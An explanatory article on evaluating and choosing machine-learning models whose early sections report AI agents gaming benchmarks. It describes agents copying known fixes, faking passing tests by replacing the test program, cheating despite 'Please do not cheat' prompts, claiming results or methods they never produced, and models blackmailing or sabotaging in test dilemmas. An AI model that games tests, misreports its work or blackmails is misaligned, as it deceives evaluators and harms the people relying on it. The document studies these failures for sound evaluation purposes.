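Opus 4.8 Max would have scored about 32% if Cursor had counted the retrieved fixes as failures, but it scored 73.0% when it couldn't look them up. So it was able to solve most of the problems whose answers it had copied. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those (about two thirds) when GitHub was blocked. Copying is a reason to discard the score, but testing whether the agent can solve the problems itself requires a new run in which it can't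 copy.

Closing these routes can also change which model a developer would choose. Cursor's results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, include these four models:

| Tasks passed (%) | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0 | 75.2 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Opus 4.8 comes first either way. The order of the other three reverses, with Composer 2.5 going from almost three points ahead of Opus 4.6 to more than four behind.

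How evaluators score cheating can affect a measurement even more than this. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the range was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

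Looking up a fix is sometimes good engineering. If a firm's software depends on a public library with a known bug, a good engineer would check whether the library's maintainers had already fixed it. An agent that does this is useful to the firm, but its score is weak evidence of how it will handle a bug in the firm's private code, which nobody has fixed yet. Jain similarly points out that some evaluations are meant to measure how well agents use the surrounding material, and that developers should first decide what they want to measure.

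Other exploits have no honest use. Dan and colleagues point out that the original benchmark ran its tests in the same workspace the agent had just used. Their scripted agent got full marks without changing any of the project's code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Their new version of the benchmark applies the agent's changes to a clean copy before testing and lets the agent connect only to its own model during the task.

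Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, distinguish cheating from weak tests. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't show the intended ability, for instance because the tests accepted incomplete work. They call it a violation only if there is also evidence that the agent bypassed the evaluation or misrepresented its work, that it knowingly chose to do so (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and that this affected the grade or was meant to. A developer choosing a model should discount every unearned pass, but a violation is also a warning about how the agent may behave elsewhere.

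On 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed, Luo and colleagues found violations on 36. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed only 36 of the tasks, with violations on four. Fable 5 therefore leads by 49 to 36 on all passes, but Fable 5.1 leads by 32 to 13 on passes without a violation. The models ran under different conditions, so the comparison is only descriptive. The labels also involve judgement. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into earned and unearned passes and disagreed on five, and the same person was stricter each time.

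Asking an agent not to cheat may not help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a test METR published in 2025 in which the cheating rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, so a developer can't infer a candidate's cheating rate from its capability.

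A failed test can be misleading too. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and in 141 of these the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. In one, agents followed the instructions and reported an app's name as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". An agent that had copied the official fix would have passed, and so would have scored higher than the agents that followed the instructions.

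### The right result with the wrong explanation

A scientific agent can get a correct result without cheating and still be wrong about why it is correct. Eulig (2026) studied this in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* with a simulated light detector buried in ice. A muon or electron passing through the ice produces flashes of light called Cherenkov radiation. The agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times at one detector could distinguish the two particles. They could run the simulation up to six times, with 50 particles in each run.

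One measure known to work is the share of photons that arrive within a short time $W$ of the first one:

$$f_{\text{early}}(W) = \frac{\text{photons arriving less than } W \text{ after the first}}{\text{all photons from that particle}}.$$

With $W$ at one nanosecond and the particle passing 10 metres away, the average is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the part of its track whose light is aimed at the detector produces a sharp first burst. An electron starts a shower of other particles, whose light spreads over about ten nanoseconds.

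Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of four prompts, and ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once each on every prompt. The last two columns count the runs (or "episodes") in which an agent defended a correct result with a wrong explanation.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Opus 4.6 | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question, with free choice of distances from 10 to 25 metres | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
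| B | Fixed distances and five required steps, including one to challenge its conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The working measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Background claims, one partly true and one false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The three prompt A agents made the same mistake. They noticed that early light mattered, but they defined "early" as the first 20–25% of the time between a particle's first and last photons. This measure separated the particles well at 10 metres, with values of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper first burst, which is the opposite of what happens.

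The measure actually depended on the number of photons. At 10 metres, an electron typically produced 114 detected photons and a muon 14. Among 114 photons, a few are likely to arrive very late and stretch the time range. Suppose most of the light arrives in the first 10 nanoseconds. If the last photon arrives at 20 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the range covers five nanoseconds and only part of the light. If the last photon arrives at 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter covers 25 nanoseconds and nearly all of the light. At 25 metres, both particles produced only about four detected photons, so both scored 0.51.

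Eulig proposes a regime-shift check for explanations like these:

1. Take the agent's explanation of why its measure works.
2. Use it to predict which particle will score higher in a nearby condition that the agent didn't use to support the claim.
3. Find or simulate data for that condition.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it.

With prompt B, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that arrival times should be more spread out for electrons than for muons at every distance. This was true at 10 metres, where the spread was 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons. But the agent's own data already showed the opposite at 20 metres, with 9.10 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.25 for muons, so the explanation fails the check.

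The check caught four of the seven wrong explanations. It missed the three from prompt A because those agents had honestly limited their claims to short distances and so made no general prediction that could fail. Eulig caught those three by calculating the known measure on the same data, which requires already knowing a measure that works. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven doesn't show how well the checks would work on new episodes.

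The check could also reject a true explanation. In the pooled data, muons' arrival times are more spread out than electrons' at 25 metres, but 5 of 26 single runs showed the reverse. An agent that correctly predicted the pooled result would therefore fail about one time in five if the check used a single run. Repeating the simulation would make this less likely.

The study is too small to estimate how often agents make such mistakes, and the models are no longer current. Eulig alone classified the episodes. The count also depends on the rule. The three prompt A agents each presented another measure as their main one, so a rule that considered only the main measure might have excluded them.

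A larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found related problems in 800 research runs from eight combinations of model and software. It identified 45 kinds of failure, many of which weren't visible in the final report. For example, an agent might claim a result that its code didn't produce, or describe a method it never ran. An AI judge with access to the code, logs and data found 81% of the failures that human experts had marked, compared with 64% for one that read only the transcript.

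A laboratory could still use the prompt A measure as it is if it only needs to separate particles at 10 metres. If it wants to publish a claim about how muons and electrons differ, the explanation needs to be right.

### Broken rules and correct answers

Some tasks have rules about how to reach the answer. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) studied teams of AI agents in which three agents supply reports, a fourth combines them into a decision, and a fifth carries it out. In one task, two independent reports support the answer BETA, with a weight of two each. Two others support DELTA, with a weight of three each, but both are copies of one news agency story. Under the rules, copies count only once, so BETA should win by four to three.

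Han broke the step that applies this rule, so both copies counted and DELTA led by six to four. The team still answered BETA, because the agent making the decision also had the rule in its instructions and discounted the extra copy itself. Anyone who checked only the answer would have thought every step had worked.

To check that the broken rule caused any difference, Han stopped each run just before the relevant step and continued it three ways: unchanged, with the rule broken, and with the rule restored. When Han broke the rules for accepting and weighing evidence, the team was still right in 43 of 72 runs. Most of the failures came from a limit on how much the agents could write, and with a higher limit the team was right in 58 of 72. Han also broke several kinds of rule in a separate task about allocating work, and 28 of 137 runs still gave the best possible allocation.

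Han also broke the rules for passing information on, keeping records up to date and carrying out decisions. In the first set of tasks, none of the 216 runs with these rules broken gave a correct answer, because the team had no way to reach one. The rules for accepting evidence, by contrast, are safeguards, which matter only when bad evidence arrives and nothing else catches it. Tests based on outcomes are therefore most likely to miss a broken safeguard. Han chose the tasks and broke the rules on purpose, so the results don't show how often this happens in real systems.

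Breaking a rule is enough to disqualify a candidate on the legitimacy ground when the rule protects something other than the answer's correctness. For example, if a hospital's agent must get a patient's consent before opening their file, a correct diagnosis doesn't excuse opening it without consent.

If the rule is only there to prevent errors, its value depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices, three of them fraudulent, and a person is supposed to approve each payment. An agent that skips approval and pays everything handles 997 correctly. An agent that asks for approval avoids the three frauds but leaves ten genuine invoices unpaid at the deadline, so it handles 990 correctly. The first agent scores better, but the firm should probably reject it, because one large fraud could cost far more than ten late payments.

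Other rules require one of several safe ways to do something. For example, a programming agent might be told to run the tests before it edits a file, but instead edit a copy and run the tests before replacing the original. This protects the original equally well. Rejecting the agent for that alone would be too strict, unless the firm also needs its agents to follow instructions exactly.

Each of these decisions requires records of what the agents did. Han asked an AI model to diagnose the broken runs. It identified the broken rule in 26% of them from the agents' public outputs, and in 63% when it could also read internal records. But with a general prompt, it gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases where the records were insufficient to tell whether the agents had broken a rule. Prompts that spelled out what counts as evidence largely prevented this, although many of the responses to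 them were unusable. If a candidate's records are incomplete, a developer should run it again with better logging before accepting or rejecting it.

### Good conduct learned too narrowly

A policy can also behave well in a test because it has learned how to behave in situations like that test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

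They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the responses in the training examples also discussed the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this material. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

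Training worked better with examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, so the AI itself has no opportunity to misbehave. With 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material, the model did as well on the test as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better in the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than only showing it good behaviour. Their experiments fit that explanation but don't isolate it, because the quality of the written advice mattered too. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19%. They also measured behaviour, not the internal mechanism, and say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

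Training a model on scenarios like those in a test makes the test less useful for choosing between models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training, scored zero. A developer comparing their blackmail rates would have seen almost no difference, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

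## Should a flawed candidate be rejected, repaired or restricted?

A developer should reject a flawed candidate if a rule forbids its mechanism, or if another candidate would do less harm in the conditions where people will use it. Repair is worth trying when the developer knows what the shortcut is and has data on which it fails. Restriction can work if the developer can tell which inputs come from conditions that testing covered. The choice depends heavily on how many inputs will come from untested conditions, but a rough estimate is often enough.

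### The break-even point

In the cow-and-camel example, the shape-based model A is right on 93% of photographs everywhere. The background-based model B is right on 95% of familiar ones but only 50% of those from the new location. If a share $p$ of the photographs in use come from the new location, B's accuracy is

$$95(1-p) + 50p = 95 - 45p.$$

A stays at 93%, so it is the better choice once $p$ exceeds 2/45, or about 4.4%. If one photograph in 50 comes from the new location, B scores 94.1% and the developer should keep it despite its shortcut. The developer should choose A if the share is one in ten, because B's score then falls to 90.5%.

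The developer can't estimate $p$ from the validation data, because they contain no photographs from the new location. The developer has to use something else, such as where the app's customers live, but only needs to know whether $p$ is above or below 4.4%.

This assumes that B definitely relies on the background, but usually the developer has only the result of a fallible check. Suppose 30% of candidates rely on a shortcut, and the check flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it flags 240 of the 300 with a shortcut and 70 of the 700 without. A flagged candidate therefore has a 77% chance of relying on a shortcut (240 of 310), and one that passes has a 9% chance (60 of 690).

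If a wrongly flagged candidate keeps its 95% everywhere, B loses the 45 points only with probability $q$, the chance that it relies on the shortcut. The break-even share is then $2/(45q)$:

| What the developer knows about B | Chance of a shortcut | A is better once $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on the background | 100% | 4.4% |
| The check flagged it | 77% | 5.7% |
| Nobody has checked it | 30% | 14.8% |
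| It passed the check | 9% | 51% |

So the check can change the decision only if $p$ is between 5.7% and 51%. Below that range B is the better bet even with a flag, and above it A is better even if B passes. (These figures treat A as known to be sound. If A has merely passed the same check, and would also lose 45 points if the check had missed something, the 5.7% becomes about 6.5%.)

The result also depends on how common shortcuts are among the candidates. If only 5% rely on one, a candidate flagged by the same check has a 30% chance of relying on a shortcut, and the break-even share rises to 15%.

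### Unequal harms and forbidden mechanisms

Accuracy counts every error the same. Suppose A and B are X-ray classifiers with these accuracies, and the changed condition is a portable scanner that staff use for patients too ill to move. If an error on those patients does $k$ times as much harm as an error on anyone else, the break-even share becomes

$$p = \frac{2}{2 + 43k}.$$

This is the original 4.4% when $k = 1$ and about 0.46% when $k = 10$, so at $k = 10$ one portable scan in every 200 would be enough to make A the better choice.

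The harm can also be concentrated in a small group. If 3% of patients attend a clinic where B's cue fails, B's overall accuracy is 93.65%, slightly better than A's. But at that clinic B is right only half the time, while A would be right 93% of the time. A hospital that owes every patient a minimum standard should choose by worst-group accuracy here, which favors A, and accept slightly lower overall accuracy.

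If the law forbids a mechanism, no value of $p$ makes it acceptable, so the decision depends on how sure the developer is that the candidate uses it. A flag with a 77% chance of being right is a good reason to run a more decisive test, such as changing only the applicant's sex. A candidate that passes still has a 9% chance of using the forbidden information, which may be too high to accept. If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, passing both lowers the chance to about 2%.

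### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the features computed by earlier layers into a score for each class. Suppose a network computes a shape feature $s$ and a background feature $b$, each +1 for evidence of a cow and −1 for evidence of a camel, and its last layer computes $s + 3b$. A cow on a beach scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network answers "camel". It has detected the cow's shape but gives it too little weight. Changing the last layer to $3s$ would correct the answer without changing the earlier layers.

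Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that real networks often learn to recognise an object even when they rely on its background. They trained one network on bird pictures where the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when they put the same birds on plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds got 95.5%. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched background in training went from 38.4% to 94%. Pretraining on ImageNet may have helped these networks recognise birds, but the researchers found similar results on other data without pretraining.

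One repair is to train the network as usual, throw away its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. In the bird example, this set has as many water birds on land as on water.

| Accuracy (%) | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
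| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages, which weight each group by its share of the training data, fell on all four tasks. The repaired model is therefore a worse choice for someone whose inputs resemble the training data, and the break-even question applies again.

The method takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even with more than a million pictures. But the developer must know the cue and label it on the examples used to train the new layer. The network should not have trained on those examples already.

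Retraining the last layer can't help if the earlier layers don't represent the right feature well. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures that had a handwritten digit in the top half and the real subject below. They could usually recover the right feature, even from networks with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The exception was when the digit predicted the class perfectly in training and the subject, a car or a truck, was much harder to learn than the digit.

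Retraining only the last layer may also change too little. When a picture's shape and texture conflict, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the network's last layer on pictures with the texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%.

### Removing the cue

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) presents two versions of Class Artifact Compensation, a method that targets one known cue. Someone first has to identify which pictures contain the cue, for instance by clustering heatmaps and looking at the groups.

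The first method adds the cue to pictures of every class and continues training, so that the cue no longer points to any one class. The researchers tried it on handwritten digits after colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit. The original networks were about 99% accurate on similar test data, but when every test digit was coloured, the accuracy of some fell to about 10%. After the extra training, all the networks did nearly as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

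On ImageNet the results were less consistent. Adding cues to the pictures themselves helped with a jigsaw pattern and with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons. It made little difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, though adding that watermark to other pictures hadn't affected the original model much either.

The second version needs no further training. It finds a direction $v$ in the activations that separates pictures with the cue from pictures without it, and moves every picture to the same position along that direction:

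$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z),$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the cue. If $v$ is (1, 0), $z$ is (1, 1.5) and a picture's activation is (5, 2), the new activation is (1, 2). The first number no longer varies between pictures, so later layers can't use it.

This works only if the useful information lies at right angles to the cue. In ImageNet's class of stoles (a kind of shawl), every picture with rounded corners shows the same person wearing the same blue stole. The direction that Anders and colleagues calculated therefore captured both the corners and the stole. Removing it at a late layer made the network rely less on the stole and more on the corners.

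### Training on explanations

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have a person mark which parts of each input should be irrelevant, then penalise the network in training if its output is sensitive to them. They add this term to the usual loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^{2}.$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 if part $d$ of input $n$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The derivative measures how much the output would change if part $d$ changed slightly.

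"Right for the Right Reasons" tested a repair on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square corresponded to the digit. In the test, the shades were random, and an ordinary network got only 55% right. Training with the squares marked as irrelevant raised accuracy to about 96%, the same as the network achieved on normal digits.

Setting $\lambda$ is itself a model-selection problem. Choosing it by validation score would favour the network that uses the grey squares if the validation data has them too. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss.

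Marking examples can take a lot of work. In one case, a network could classify a set of small coloured pictures by either of two rules. Getting it to switch rules took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included some of them.

If nobody knows which features to mark as irrelevant, the same penalty can produce new candidates. The developer trains one network, marks the features it relied on most as irrelevant, trains another with the penalty, and repeats. An expert then chooses among networks that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched normal accuracy. A developer whose candidates all share one shortcut could use this method to get a better pool.

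### Which repair works best?

Later work has made repair less dependent on knowing the cue. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) alter each picture just enough to change the model's answer, then ask a teacher whether the right answer has changed too. If making a watermark bolder switches the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the teacher still labels the person "not smiling", and the researchers add the altered picture to the training data with that label. The teacher has to recognise a smile but doesn't have to suspect the watermark.

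*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared this with the other repairs under hard conditions. Most of its datasets had 1,000 pictures for training and validation, with only ten in each of the smallest groups. The table gives each method's accuracy, averaged with equal weight for every group. Methods that need labels showing which pictures contain the cue had correct ones. "Direction penalty" is a later form of Class Artifact Compensation that penalises the model during training for sensitivity to the cue's direction.

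| Average group accuracy (%) | No repair | Last layer | Cue removed | Direction penalty | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, cue is background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiles, cue is a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Cancer, hospital predicts both classes | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, hospital predicts one class | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
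| Ovarian follicles, cue is size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The altered-picture method did best on six of the nine datasets, including three of these five. Bender, one of the study's two authors, helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The teacher was a model trained on balanced data. A developer with a real shortcut problem wouldn't have such a model, although a human expert could take its place. The method brought no improvement on the second cancer dataset, and the researchers couldn't work out why, partly because they couldn't judge whether the altered tissue looked right.

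The comparison put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. To treat all the methods alike, it reused pictures the network had trained on, usually 32 of them. The network often classified all of these correctly already, which left almost nothing to learn from. On the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training pictures, this simple method came within about a point of the best.

Repairing a network with wrong labels for the cue can make it worse. When the researchers used heatmap clustering to find the large and small follicles, the direction penalty gave 68.8%, which was worse than the unrepaired network. For two datasets where the cue was a person's sex, clustering produced no usable labels.

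*Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) offers another way to avoid labelling the cue. A vision-language model ranks the parts of each picture by relevance to the task. Training then keeps the top-ranked part and swaps the rest for parts of other pictures. Averaged over four datasets, this method had a worst-group accuracy of 65.3%, compared with 62.5% for last-layer retraining with correct labels. But on celebrity hair colour, it reached only 60.9%, compared with 84.1% for last-layer retraining. When Feng and colleagues added 50% noise to the labels, worst-group accuracy fell by between 3.6 and 18.6 points for last-layer retraining and four other methods that depend on those labels.

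A developer with a known cue and a few hundred correctly labelled examples should probably try last-layer retraining first, since it takes little compute. Any repaired model is a new candidate and needs testing again, including for shortcuts it didn't have before. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which repairs medical exam questions that AI models can answer using shortcuts, recommends validating each repair, discarding unsafe ones and recording the remaining risk. The paper describes its repaired questions as "shortcut-mitigated under the tested probes, not shortcut-free", and the same description would suit a repaired model.

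### Restricting where people use it

Restriction keeps the flawed candidate but uses it only in conditions where the developer has tested it. The animal app could send photographs from familiar places to B and all others to A. If 10% of photographs come from the new location and the app sorts every photograph correctly, it is right on 94.8% of them, better than either model alone. If it mistakes a fifth of the new photographs for familiar ones, it is still right on 93.9%, and it remains more accurate than A until about 19% of photographs come from the new location. If there is no second model, the app can pass unfamiliar photographs to a person.

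A useful restriction would name the department, scanner and software version as well as the hospital. "Use only at Mount Sinai" would be too broad for the pneumonia networks, because scanners differed between departments of that hospital. The defect detector described earlier got much worse after the resizing software changed, although nothing changed in the factory.

*All I Hear is Noise* calls for rigorous validation of health models beyond the conditions in which researchers collected the data. A restricted model hasn't met that standard and should stay restricted until it does.

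Conditions can also change after release. If the share of photographs from the new location grows from 2% to 10%, B's accuracy falls from 94.1% to 90.5%. A developer who labels 100 photographs a month would probably miss this, since the margin of error is nearly five points. With 400 photographs, the margin is a little over two points, and the developer would probably notice the drop. Counting the photographs from new places needs no labels and would reveal the change much sooner. But counting works only for changes that somebody thought to record, so labelling a small random sample is still worthwhile.

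Using a model can change the conditions that made it accurate. Ross and colleagues describe a model meant to help prioritise care for pneumonia patients. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, although they are in fact at greater risk, because those in the data had received better care. If a hospital used the model to decide who gets better care, patients with asthma could lose that care, and the prediction would become false even in the hospital where it had been accurate.

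Restriction also does nothing about a forbidden mechanism, which is just as illegitimate in the conditions the developer tested.

### When the check picks the winner

The calculations so far treat the check as a test of one candidate. When a developer uses it to choose the best of several, the winner's score is partly luck. Suppose 50 candidates are equally sound, each with a true score of 0.50, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 50 measured scores will be about 0.61 on average. The developer will think that candidate is better than the rest, but it would probably score near 0.50 if measured again.

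This contributed to the inflated validation scores in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of its validation sets had only two pictures in each of the smallest groups, and a model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. The researchers think that repair methods with few settings were less affected, because a narrower search is less likely to find a model that scores well by chance.

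Repeated attempts at repair cause a related problem. Suppose a developer adjusts and rechecks every flagged candidate, up to five checks in total. If the adjustments leave the shortcut in place and the check's mistakes are independent, a candidate with a shortcut has a 67% chance of eventually passing, compared with 20% after one check. Even though the check is no worse, the chance that a passing candidate relies on a shortcut rises from 9% to 22%.

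Training directly against a check can be even worse, because the model may learn to pass the check while keeping the fault. The penalty on explanations, for example, measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a network treats all squares darker than a certain shade alike, and all lighter ones alike. A slight change in most squares doesn't affect its output, so the penalty is close to zero, but a large change in shade still changes the answer. Ross and colleagues could rule this out because they also tested with random shades. Anders and colleagues cite evidence that someone can manipulate a model to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions, and conclude that penalties of this kind don't guarantee a corrected model. Selection alone can have a similar effect, as when the activation score on the Amylase task favoured networks that had collapsed.

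Bender and colleagues use "feedback accuracy" to choose between rounds of their repair. This is the share of altered pictures in which the teacher agrees that the right answer has changed. It is a sensible replacement for validation accuracy when the validation data contain the shortcut. But the teacher also supplies the corrections used in training, so a high score could partly reflect the teacher's blind spots.

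The remedy is to keep one check out of selection and use it only for a final audit:

1. Before comparing candidates, choose the audit and write down what would count as failing it.
2. Use the other checks as often as necessary to select, repair and tune.
3. Run the audit once, on the candidate chosen for release.
4. If it fails, don't go down the list until something passes. That would turn the audit into another selection check, and the next candidate needs a fresh one.

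In the example with five attempts, suppose the audit has the same error rates as the first check but makes its mistakes independently. A candidate that passes the audit then has a 6% chance of relying on a shortcut, down from 22%. If the audit tends to miss the same shortcuts as the first check, passing it may barely lower that 22%, so the audit should use different data and preferably a different method. For example, a developer who selected an X-ray model by its internals could audit it on labelled X-rays from a hospital whose data was not used for training or selection.
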